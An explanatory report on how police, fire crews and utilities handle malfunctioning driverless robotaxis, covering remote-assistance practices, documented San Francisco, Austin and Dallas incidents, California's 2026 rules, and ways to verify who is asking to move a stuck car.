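# How police, fire crews and utilities deal with malfunctioning autonomous vehicles and robots, and who pays

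## Driverless fleets and the people called when they fail

Several companies run fleets of robotaxis, or driverless taxis, in American cities. Occasionally one stops in the street and stays there, blocking traffic or a fire engine. It has no driver to move it, so the job falls to the company's staff, who may be thousands of miles away, and to whoever is already in the street, usually a police officer or a fire crew.

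Early on a Sunday morning in March 2026, ambulances were heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A robotaxi from Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the largest US fleet, was picking up a passenger nearby. It began a U-turn and stopped sideways in the road in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a bystander's video and scanned a QR code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's staff. He took about 30 seconds to get in, and nearly a minute more to disengage the self-driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance had left to find another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

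That was a good outcome for this kind of incident. An officer was nearby, he knew what the QR code was for, and somebody answered.

### How the car drives, and when it asks for help

An automated driving system replaces the driver, using sensors, computers and software to do the whole job of driving. When it meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a person at a support centre and keeps working on the problem while it waits. Nobody watches over it remotely the way an air traffic controller watches a plane.

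In remote assistance, a driverless car's system sends questions to a person called a remote assistant. Waymo's *Fleet response*, a company explainer, gives the example of a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, where the system asks which lane the cones close. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which can be rewound, and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. Usually an answer is enough, but in harder cases the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The driving system checks the proposal against its own view of the road and may reject it.

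Each exchange lasts seconds, so one assistant can serve many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio works as long as the cars don't all need help at once.

A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time from somewhere else, whereas a remote assistant can only suggest what the car should do. The difference matters a great deal to a fire captain when a robotaxi is blocking the station door. If the driving system finds no safe way to follow the assistant's suggestion, the car stays where it is.

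In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies what their remote staff can do. Answering for Aurora, Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the company's driverless trucks accept no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator from anyone, which also keeps hackers from driving one away. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox told the senator that their staff don't drive remotely either. Waymo gave the same answer with one exception, a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a lane on a high-speed road to the shoulder. As of February, Waymo had never used it outside training.

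Tesla differs from the other companies in letting remote staff drive its cars. According to its letter, they can, as a last resort, take control of a car at or near a standstill and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this avoids waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to recover the car by hand, which is roughly what happens elsewhere.

Not every company lets remote staff drive its vehicles, mostly because of delay. Waymo puts the median one-way lag between car and assistant at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car doing 30 mph covers about 13 feet, and a car doing 2 mph covers less than a foot. Delay is therefore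 a strong argument against remote driving at traffic speed, but a much weaker one against moving a stationary car out of the way, which is all that most responders want. Aurora's security argument against remote driving applies at any speed, but without remote driving a person has to go to the truck when its software is stuck.

Nearly all of this comes from the companies themselves and calls for caution. All seven refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff step in. They also all said their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

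### Why the fallback is a stop

A confused human driver can edge forward, mount a kerb or ask a police officer what to do, but a driverless car has fewer options. When the driving system can't continue safely, it is supposed to bring the car to a stable, stopped state, ideally on the shoulder or in a parking space. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition. Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway if nobody answers a request for help, and Zoox's robotaxis can pull over without a connection to their support centre. If the connection drops during a support session, Motional's cars move to or hold a safe position and stop.

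The reasoning for stopping is sound but incomplete. There is no driver to hand over to, and a stationary car is less likely to run somebody over. This kind of general caution may partly explain why, in Waymo's (2026) own analysis of 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

But "minimal risk" covers the risk from the car's own driving, not the risk to the patient in the ambulance behind it. Markey's office also objected that the idea assumes the car can reach the roadside without help. The Austin car, for example, was halfway through a U-turn. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on autonomous vehicle safety, told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", and that machine learning is at its worst in those situations.

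The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a vehicle immobilisation as a stop in an active travel lane from which someone must retrieve the car, or drive it away in person or remotely. The Austin stop would seem to qualify, but a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off by itself would not. Until the 2026 rules made operators report immobilisations, the state's vehicle department knew of them only from social media and the news, so any earlier count is patchy.

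### Who can move a stuck car

A stopped driverless car may start moving again without help once traffic clears or its software finds a path. Waymo says its driving system resolves the vast majority of the queries it sends to human assistants before they answer.

If that fails, remote staff can suggest a path and talk to the passenger. At Waymo, a senior US-based group called the Event Response Team also deals with police and arranges towing. Tesla's staff can lock and unlock doors, reboot systems and move the car a short distance forward or back. At most companies, remote staff can't overrule a driving system that finds no safe way to move.

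The operator (the company that runs the fleet, which California law calls the "manufacturer") may also send a roadside crew who can get in and drive the car. The crew must first get through any traffic jam the car has caused.

Responders are often already at the scene. The term covers police, fire and ambulance crews, as well as the dispatchers, traffic officers and utility workers who deal with these cars on site or by phone. They can hold back traffic and keep people clear. They can also drive the car away if they can get into it and take it out of self-driving mode, though in Austin the officer needed Waymo's staff on the line to do that. A much worse case occurred in August 2025, when a driverless car became stranded near an active grass fire outside Redwood City, California. A Highway Patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB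 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, published by Senator Dave Cortese's office. Cortese was promoting a bill at the time, and his office didn't explain why it took so long.

That leaves the tow truck. It needs no cooperation from the software, but somebody has to call it and it has to get through.

### Who decides whether the fleets may run

U.S. states decide whether driverless cars may operate. New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey still required a human behind the wheel in May 2026, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?* (2026). New York City had let Waymo test eight cars with safety drivers under permits that expired at the end of March.

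Where driverless service is legal, permits usually come from the state's vehicle department. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues them in stages: testing with a driver on board, testing without one, then deployment, which allows commercial service. By June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver. Only six had ever received a permit to test without one, and three had received a deployment permit for cars with no human driver. Companies also need a separate license from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

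The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency that handles vehicle defects. It collects crash reports, opens investigations and oversees recalls, but it doesn't license fleets. Operators reported 927 crashes to it in the year to June 2026, a count that leaves out robotaxis that hold up an ambulance without touching anything. In July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with responders. In the letter, excerpted in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, he noted that human drivers who do this face fines and even jail. He summoned the companies to meetings and threatened enforcement, but set no new rule.

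Cities run fire departments but have very little say over robotaxi fleets. Neither California nor Texas lets a city license robotaxis or cap their number. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state utilities commission to reject Waymo's request to run commercially across the city, citing a series of 911 calls about robotaxis and unplanned stops that lasted from minutes to hours. In August, the commission allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The state DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet instead. It revoked the permit only after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet that October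 and the company faced claims that it had misrepresented the crash.

California passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. Together with the DMV's rules of April 28, 2026, it forms the country's most comprehensive set of rules for how operators and responders deal with each other. The rules cover emergency phone lines, control of the car on the street, orders to clear an area, and police notices of traffic violations. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also lists powers the department lacked in 2023, such as limiting a fleet's size or where it may drive. Another state law adds duties from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

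After robotaxis blocked responders, Texas later adopted its own state rules requiring licensing and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

### How many cars there are

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its reported target for the end of 2026 was 8,000 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). That would have meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, so the target was probably aspirational. Waymo's service covered six US cities in February and 15 metropolitan areas by October, by Herger's count (2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

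Other fleets are smaller or use safety drivers more often. Tesla's service covered three cities in May 2026, and most of its rides still had a safety driver on board, according to Electrek (2026).

Waymo doesn't publish how many cars it has in each city. In September, Bloomberg estimated that it had more than 1,200 in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, over 300 in Austin, about 100 each in Nashville and Dallas, and a few dozen in Denver. Herger (2026) reproduced these figures in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. A San Francisco fire crew may well pass robotaxis on every call, while a Denver crew may not have dealt with one yet. If Waymo meets its target for 2027 and each car gets stuck as often as it does now, responders will deal with five times as many stuck cars.

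## What responders have met on the street, 2022 to 2026

San Francisco has the fullest record of how driverless cars obstruct emergency crews. Its fire officers began writing memos about the cars in April 2022, and the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2023) file of these memos runs to 112 pages. In each memo, an officer describes one incident involving a Cruise or Waymo car, and senior officers add comments as the memo moves up the chain of command. By late April 2023, the comments included "yet another" and "number 3 today!"

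### What goes wrong

The most basic problem is a car that blocks the road. At 4:06 a.m. on April 5, 2022, Engine 12 was on its way to a fire when it came up behind a garbage truck stopped in its lane. The engine would normally have gone around, but a driverless Cruise car came the other way and stopped alongside the truck. The engine was stuck until the garbage collector ran back and moved the truck.

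A car that stops outside a fire station can delay the response to any call. On June 7, 2023, a Waymo car blocked Engine 2's bay when the crew needed to leave for a medical emergency. The crew knocked on the windows to reach a Waymo employee, but getting the car into manual mode so it could move took over eight minutes, and Engine 2 missed the call. Another Waymo car had delayed the same engine for more than two minutes two days earlier.

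Cars also drive into emergency scenes. On January 24, 2023, a crew was putting out a fire on a sidewalk, with their engine in the middle of the street and all its lights on. A Cruise car drove up quickly and stopped on their hose, between the engine and the crew. An officer spoke to Cruise through the car's intercom, and it took another five minutes to move the car. Firefighters worry, too, that a stationary car might suddenly move. One officer, who had seen the cars "lurch unexpectedly", didn't want crews carrying hoses and ladders close to them.

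Some autonomous cars don't respond to people directing traffic. On June 12, 2023, Engine 18 was backing down Lincoln Way while its officer stopped traffic in the other lanes. The human drivers stopped, but a Cruise car kept heading for the officer, who had to get out of its way. A firefighter guiding the engine backwards turned to look, and the engine hit an empty parked car. Flares may not work either. In February 2023, after a house explosion, a Waymo car crept towards a fire hose even after an officer had lit a road flare, according to police video described by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An officer stood in front of the car and shouted "No!" and "You stay!", according to SFist's *SF Fire Chief Fumes Over Self-Driving Robotaxis Blocking First Responders* (2023).

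Emergency lights can make matters worse. On June 15, 2023, a fire engine with its lights on came up behind a Waymo car on Interstate 280, and the car stopped on the freeway. The crew turned their lights off so that it would drive on. Nine days later, Engine 1 met an oncoming Waymo car in a narrow street and its crew also turned off their lights, but this did not work. While dealing with the car, they were called to an unconscious patient and had to reverse out and take another route.

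Driverless cars can cause problems when they drive over fire hoses or fallen wires. On June 12, 2022, a driverless car came to water-filled hoses on Anza Street that were supplying an engine at a fire. It stopped, then accelerated to 10 or 15 mph and drove over the hoses, which did not break.

The worst case of this kind came during a storm on March 21, 2023. Falling trees had brought down the overhead wires that power the city's trolleybuses on Clay Street, and Engine 41's crew had closed a block with caution tape and sandwich boards. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, caught a wire on their roof equipment and dragged it for half a block. They went through a second line of tape before the wire, tightening as the street climbed, stopped them. Two Cruise employees came out, took manual control and backed the cars down the hill. Luckily, transit staff had already cut the power.

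Some cars stop and don't restart. On June 19, 2023, after a fire on 17th Street, Engine 29 couldn't leave because a Cruise car was in front of it and a ladder truck was behind. The car was right outside a Cruise parking lot, but technicians there told the crew they couldn't move it and that someone had to come from the company's main campus. More than ten minutes later, nobody had come. The engine got out only because the ladder truck backed up a couple of feet.

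Responders also get calls about cars that are working normally. Three times in December 2022, Cruise or OnStar, General Motors' in-car assistance service, alerted 911 to a passenger who wasn't answering. Each time, dispatchers sent police and fire crews, who found the passenger asleep.

### How many incidents, and how long they lasted

The three sleeping passengers appear in SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), a filing by the city's transportation agency against Cruise's plan to expand. According to the filing, the city began keeping count after managers at the emergency management department noticed 911 calls in late May 2022 about driverless cars blocking traffic lanes. The city logged 92 incidents between May 29 and the end of the year. Most involved Cruise, and most occurred during the hours when its commercial fleet was running. About 15% involved several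 Cruise cars at once, blocking more than one lane. The stops lasted from minutes to hours.

San Francisco compiled its 2023 log of incidents from 911 calls, staff reports, and news and social media, according to a presentation by the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2023). The fire chief and other city officials told the state utilities commission that the total since driverless service began had reached almost 600 by August 7 (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, *CPUC Status Conference*, 2023). That suggests around 500 incidents in the first seven months or so of 2023. This count may not be comparable with the earlier one, because the 2023 log also included erratic driving, such as failing to yield.

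The fire department's own reports are a much smaller set, with about 50 in 2023 by early August. That is a tiny share of its work, since its busiest engine alone goes out on about 9,100 calls a year. But the fleets were also small, and in December 2022 Cruise was asking to start its citywide service with 100 cars.

In most fire reports up to late July 2023 that give a time, the delay was between two and ten minutes. The longest stop was on May 6, when a Cruise car sat behind a battalion chief's vehicle for 20 minutes, then pulled out and narrowly missed a firefighter.

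One of the shortest stops was probably more serious. Early on July 14, Truck 5 arrived at an occupied apartment building with fire coming out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car was blocking the only two places where the truck could use its aerial ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then parked across the street, where they couldn't use the ladder. The car then drove off. Nicholson and colleagues told the commission that a fire can double in size in a minute, so the length of a stop is a poor guide to the harm it does.

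### Two disputed Cruise cases

The commission let Cruise expand on August 10, 2023. Two incidents in the following week greatly weakened Cruise's case, though the company disputed the city's account of both.

On August 14, crews were treating a pedestrian who had been badly injured by a vehicle. In a report, the fire department blamed two stopped Cruise cars for delaying the ambulance. The patient died after reaching hospital. Citing video from its cars, Cruise said one had left promptly and traffic, including another ambulance, had passed the other on its right. It also said the patient's ambulance had left as soon as the crew finished loading. The disagreement is mainly about whether the ambulance had a usable way past. Even if the cars delayed it, that wouldn't establish that the delay caused the patient's death.

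Three days later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. San Francisco (2023) said in a filing to the commission that the car had failed to yield to the truck, which was going to an emergency with its lights and sirens on. Cruise said that its car had a green light, that buildings had hidden the truck until late, and that the truck was in the oncoming lane to get round a red light. The car had detected the truck and braked, but not in time.

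These accounts of the collision are compatible, because Cruise was explaining why the car didn't yield and the city was pointing out that it had to. California law requires drivers to yield to an emergency vehicle with lights and sirens, even on a green light. Fire trucks go through red lights and use the wrong lane every day, so a driving system for cities has to handle both.

### The federal warning of July 2026

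Cruise lost its permits later that year, and since then the complaints have mostly concerned Waymo. The public record is also thinner, because it depends more on bystanders' videos and journalists. In March 2026 TechCrunch identified at least six incidents, including the Austin shooting, in which police or firefighters had to drive Waymo cars by hand during emergencies. The figure comes from Machine Herald's AI-written summary of the investigation, *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026). It covers only cases in which a responder took the wheel and a reporter found out, though six is a small number for a fleet of thousands.

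In a letter to developers on July 8, Jonathan Morrison listed problems that NHTSA had documented over several months (NHTSA, 2026). Driverless cars had driven straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. San Francisco's crews had reported similar problems three years earlier.

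Morrison also rejected an excuse in advance, writing that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Engineers use "edge case" for a situation so unusual that a system can't reasonably have been prepared for it. A car that can't handle emergency scenes, he wrote, has a "functional insufficiency", which in engineering usually means that the system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. He seems right, because although any one car may seldom meet a fire crew at work, a fleet that covers millions of miles will meet them constantly.

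The letter told developers to put their resources into the problem immediately and set an end-of-July deadline for the meetings. It named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* called Waymo the unmistakable target and reported that the company declined to comment. NHTSA often opens safety investigations into similar concerns, but as of mid-July it hadn't opened one into this issue. It did say that it had started work on performance standards for driverless cars and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017.

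No recall or formal investigation over emergency scenes appears to have followed by early December 2026, and no company seems to have published what it told the agency. Waymo's 2026 recalls dealt with other hazards. NHTSA (2026) announced one in May, covering 3,791 driving systems that might take a car into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another, over driving at speed through freeway construction zones.

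The closest thing to a follow-up is about school buses. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped buses with their red lights flashing. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the new software. This doesn't prove the fix failed, since more driving or closer attention could also produce more reports. But the agency has a dated list of incidents to check the fix against. Outsiders would have no such list if a company told NHTSA in July that it had solved the problem of emergency scenes.

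### How far to trust the numbers

The incidents in the fire department's file are well documented, and there is little reason to doubt that most happened roughly as described. The file is weaker evidence of how often such incidents occur or how their frequency has changed.

The biggest gap is that San Francisco's agencies knew how many complaints they had about each company, but not how far its cars had driven without a driver. The SFMTA acknowledged that the low number of complaints about Waymo in 2022 might reflect fewer driverless miles rather than better driving. Later in 2023, San Francisco told the commission that the situation with Waymo had worsened, but without mileage figures, this could mean that its cars were driving worse or just driving more.

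The companies had better figures and kept them private. Cruise gave NHTSA data on how often staff had to retrieve its cars, but those numbers are blacked out in the public copy. The commission approved Waymo's expansion without requiring reports on blocked streets, and San Francisco complained about this at the time. Bay Area members of Congress then asked NHTSA to collect data on retrievals, blocked lanes and interference with emergency crews, according to Kevin Mullin's office (2023). Waymo replied that it already went beyond the reporting rules, and Cruise said it shared more on-road data than most.

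Under-reporting is likely but hard to measure. Many of the 2022 stops happened late at night, when few people were around, and many people wouldn't think to call 911 about a parked robotaxi. On April 26, 2023, a senior fire officer said that many incidents were going unreported and told battalion chiefs to make sure crews filed reports. Some of the rise in reports that spring therefore probably came from better reporting. In June the department stopped treating the incidents as unusual and renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", as Mission Local (2023) reported.

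Other errors make the problem look larger than it was. Engine 18's collision with the parked car is in the file twice because a chief sent the first report back to be redone on the new form. On June 17, 2023, a crew complained about a Cruise car that had frozen at a corner, then noticed a person in the driver's seat, who smiled and waved but didn't move the car. Video is also biased toward failures, because people are more likely to film and post a robotaxi blocking an ambulance than one that pulls over properly.

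Human drivers also block fire engines. California fines drivers $490 for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, presumably because some of them don't yield. Half of the blockage in April 2022 was a garbage truck with a human driver, and an officer who got stuck behind two Cruise cars in March 2023 complained about double-parked cars in the same memo. Nobody seems to have counted how often human drivers block fire engines, so we can't tell whether a robotaxi is more likely than a human driver to get in the way.

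The evidence suggests that robotaxis are harder to move once they have stopped. The garbage collector, by contrast, came running to move the truck. Nicholson and colleagues argued that eye contact, gestures and speaking to a driver in person work much faster than any substitute the companies offered, and the fire reports support this. A fair comparison would need the number and duration of blockages caused by both robotaxis and human drivers.

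### What California's new reports will add

California's rules of April 2026 should fill some of these gaps. Operators, whether testing or in commercial service, must now report each immobilisation and their total mileage. The California State Assembly paper lists what each report must contain, and most of the items can be turned into useful figures.

| What the operator reports | What anyone can then work out |
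|---|---|
| Each immobilisation, plus total miles driven | Immobilisations per million miles, by company |
| Minutes until a person drove the car | Typical and worst delays |
| Whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or responder, or interfered with an active scene | Emergency obstructions per million miles |
| What staff tried before someone drove the car | Which methods fail most often |
| The road's speed limit, and whether the car stopped on rail tracks | How many stops happen in especially dangerous places |
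| Whether several of the company's cars stopped at once | How much of the problem comes from fleetwide failures, such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 |

These figures would have settled several arguments from 2023. Comparisons between companies will still need care, because a fleet that works downtown will meet more fire engines per mile than one in the suburbs. A rate per emergency scene encountered would be best, but the reports don't include that.

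The definition also leaves out a lot of what fire crews complained about. A car that runs over a hose and keeps going hasn't stopped, so it doesn't count. The new data also wouldn't include the car that stopped behind the battalion chief for 20 minutes or the one that kept Truck 5 from using its ladder, because both eventually drove off by themselves.

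## Reaching someone at the company who can act

When a robotaxi is in the way, the crew has to reach someone at the company who can hold it still, move it or hand over control. In Austin in March 2026, a police officer drove a robotaxi away within a minute and a half of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Dallas that May, a deputy needed about three and a half minutes.

### Making the call

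For someone standing in the street, the job comes down to five steps.

1. Work out whose car it is, and which one. When Waymo set up a 24-hour hotline in 2018, it asked callers for the number on the car's front and rear windows, the license plate and the location, as Government Fleet reported. A location alone won't do if several identical cars are stuck at the same corner.
2. Choose a channel. Waymo has a toll-free hotline for responders, and a QR code on the driver's and passenger's windows that also reaches its staff, according to Smart Cities Dive. In California, each robotaxi must have a voice link as well. A dispatcher can call instead, which frees the crew to work but means relaying every question and answer.
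3. Give your name, agency and badge number before anyone asks.
4. Give one order: keep the car still, move it to a particular spot, or release it so that you can drive it.
5. Stay on the line until the person confirms that it's done. Waymo's staff can confirm that a car won't move, and can explain how to disengage the driving system or take manual control.

Responders can reach the company faster if the dispatch centre already has its phone number. California makes each operator write a first responder interaction plan, which explains how to identify, approach, stop and move its vehicles. Since April 2026 the plan has had to include an emergency phone number, instructions for the voice link, and pictures or some other means of recognising the cars, according to the California State Assembly paper. Bray (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, told an Austin city commission that Texas operators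 must tell the state how responders can contact their support staff. The City of Austin's public web page, *Autonomous Vehicles*, also lists contact details for each company.

Nobody is going to read a company's emergency response guide while an ambulance waits. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) lists the hotline number on page 6 of at least 35. The number should be in the dispatch software or on a card in the cab.

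It also helps to call early. On the night of the Austin shooting, firefighters found four or five Waymo cars backed up at an intersection, with ambulances lining up behind them. Police and firefighters tried hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff, according to The Austin Chronicle. Austin police had noticed as early as July 2023 that driverless cars had trouble with officers directing traffic, so it makes sense to call first and use hand signals while waiting.

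Austin officials can also send an "active 911" email asking operators to keep their cars away from a major incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. The email is not much use for a car that is already stuck, because the crew needs a reply.

### The 30-second rule

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code (California 2024), which took effect on July 1, 2026, requires operators of driverless vehicles to keep a dedicated emergency line. The line must be free to public agencies and open whenever one of the operator's driverless vehicles is on a public road. A person with "situational awareness" of all the company's vehicles on public roads must answer within 30 seconds. The section doesn't define "situational awareness", but it presumably means being able to see where each vehicle is and what it is doing, which would rule out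 a recorded menu or a receptionist.

Each vehicle also needs a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach a remote operator within 30 seconds of asking. Trucks of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt, but their operators still need the phone line.

Whoever answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, "or" make it move as the official directs. Read literally, the "or" would let a company comply by being able to do only one of the three. Most companies' remote staff may be able to stop the car and release it to an officer, but they can't drive it, so they can't promise to move it. The DMV's rules add a duty to follow first responders' instructions, but remote staff can't carry out an instruction if the car lacks the control they would need.

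The 30-second limit covers only answering the call, and the operator has no deadline for then clearing the road. Axios reported that in Austin the officer spent longer taking manual control of the car than getting into it. Austin police later told a city council committee that moving the car took a few minutes, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). The police don't seem to have published a separate figure for reaching Waymo's staff. For comparison, the police chief said officers and paramedics had responded to the shooting within 57 seconds.

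California's legislators did set a deadline for action elsewhere in the same section. When an official orders a fleet to leave or avoid an area, the operator has two minutes to pass the order on to its cars. A deadline for clearing a road would be harder to set, because a car may be stuck in traffic or have a flat tyre. But a deadline for releasing the car to an officer seems feasible, since that depends almost entirely on the company.

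Enforcement is fairly light. The DMV cannot renew a permit, or approve an expansion of where and when a fleet may drive, unless the operator certifies that it complies, but Section 38751 sets no fine for a slow answer. The state's new immobilisation reports record how many minutes passed before a person drove the car, but not when a responder first called, so they won't show how much of that time the responder spent on the phone. During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, before the rule took effect, Waymo left one dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes.

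### The Dallas gas explosion

On May 28, 2026 (the date Audacy gives), a gas explosion and fire at an apartment building in the Oak Cliff area of Dallas killed three people. The fire needed more than 100 firefighters at its peak. Jonathan Banda, a Dallas County deputy constable, found an empty Waymo car sideways in a nearby street, and his body camera recorded what followed. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) gives the fullest account.

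Banda repeatedly told the car to go forward, and reached in and grabbed the steering wheel. He pressed the button for rider support, and a Waymo employee answered through the car's speakers, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. Banda said there was a fire around the corner and the car had to move. The employee asked for a second, then more than 30 seconds later said the system seemed to be having an issue. The employee asked for Banda's agency and badge number only after he offered to move the car himself. Banda protested, the employee unlocked the car, and Banda drove it out of the street.

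The request for a badge number accounts for at most part of the delay. It came after Banda had tried to talk to the car and waited for a connection, and after an attempt to fix the problem remotely had failed. California's rule might not have helped, because the call would have met the standard if the employee answered within 30 seconds of Banda pressing the button, however long the car then stayed put.

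The order of events probably caused a longer delay. Banda first asked Waymo to move the car, which its employee apparently couldn't do. If he had first asked for the car's release, he might have saved at least half a minute. But a deputy at a gas explosion shouldn't have to know which request to make first. The employee could have started unlocking the car while working on the remote fix.

Waymo disputes that the car was in the way. It said the car was making a three-point turn and yielding to traffic, and that the street "remained clear" while Banda dealt with it. FOX 10 Phoenix described the car as partially blocking the route fire trucks needed. Banda recalled hearing sirens and said another engine was coming down the street with hoses as Waymo released the car. Both accounts may be right, because a gap that lets cars through can be too narrow for a fire engine. Neither outlet reported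 that an engine had to wait.

### Checking who is calling

Waymo had a good reason to ask who Banda was. Anyone can press a rider-support button or scan a QR code, and whoever gets the car released has a working vehicle, perhaps with a passenger in it. People do interfere with these cars. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their hoods. An Austin fire official named McElearney told Axios Austin that responders should have more authority to take control of the cars, and that cybersecurity rules should keep bad actors from doing the same. It's hard to make taking control easier for responders without also making it easier for bad actors.

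But a badge number read aloud proves very little. An impostor could invent one, and it's not clear how an employee in another state could check it within seconds. The number is mostly useful as a record of who took the car, and the company could collect that afterwards. The car's own cameras offer better evidence, because faking a uniform and a patrol car with flashing lights takes much more effort than making up a number.

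How thoroughly the company should check someone's identity also depends on whether the car has a passenger. If it does, releasing the car to an impostor, or even holding it still for one, could endanger the passenger, so a few more seconds of checking seem justified. The Dallas car was empty. The worst likely result of releasing it too readily was the theft of a car the company could track, while a delay could hold up a fire engine on its way to a burning building. In such a case, Waymo should release the car before asking for a badge number.

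Stronger checks exist, at least in principle.

| Check | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Callback | The employee calls the agency's dispatch centre on a known number to confirm the request | Adds a second call when dispatchers are busiest |
| Dispatch-issued code | Dispatch gives the officer a short code that the operator can verify | Every agency needs to join in advance, and others may overhear the code on the radio |
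| Pre-registered number | The operator recognises the phone number of the incoming call | Useless on an unlisted phone or the car's own voice link, and callers can fake a number |

There don't seem to be any published timings for these methods, so this comparison is based on how they should work. A callback is probably the hardest to fool and the slowest. A pre-registered number is the quickest, but it wouldn't have helped Banda, who spoke through the car, and it would have helped the Austin officer only if his cellphone had been on the list. A code works on any channel, but a code scheme could easily miss an agency like Banda's, which was a county constable's precinct rather than the city's police or fire department.

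The most promising arrangement is probably a pre-registered line from each dispatch centre to the company. A dispatcher could use it to vouch for the officer at the car while the officer talks to the operator directly. This needs no new equipment in the street and would cover any agency the dispatch centre can reach by radio.

Section 38751 neither requires nor forbids an identity check. The closest thing to registration is the process for orders to clear an area. After an official notifies the operator that they want to send such orders, the operator has 30 business days to supply everything needed to send them. The official and the operator could exchange phone numbers for calls about single cars at the same time.

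### Who may give the order

In California, an "emergency response official" may make these calls and give these orders. By law, the term includes but is not limited to emergency dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of its rules, defines "first responder" to include law enforcement, fire department and emergency medical personnel. Neither definition mentions utility crews.

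A gas or electricity company could argue that its crews qualify anyway. The law defines an emergency as a sudden event that needs immediate action to protect life, health, property or "essential public services", and a ruptured gas main or a fallen power line surely fits. An operator could reply that this definition doesn't settle who may give orders in an emergency. To avoid that dispute during an emergency, a utility crew should ask a 911 dispatcher to call the operator, because the law names dispatchers. Transit and traffic staff who aren't peace officers should do the same.

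Fewer responders have the right to use a car's own controls. Some vehicles have an override system that lets someone at the vehicle immobilise or move it. California requires operators to give law enforcement and firefighters access to this system and training in its use. The requirement doesn't cover paramedics, although they count as first responders and can give orders by phone. This is a problem when the car is blocking an ambulance and no police officer or firefighter has arrived.

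### Who answers, and from where

Waymo's remote assistants work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, but only the US-based Event Response Team is supposed to deal with police. Waymo hasn't said how big that team is. About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at a typical moment, half of them in the United States, so the team probably has no more than 35 people on duty.

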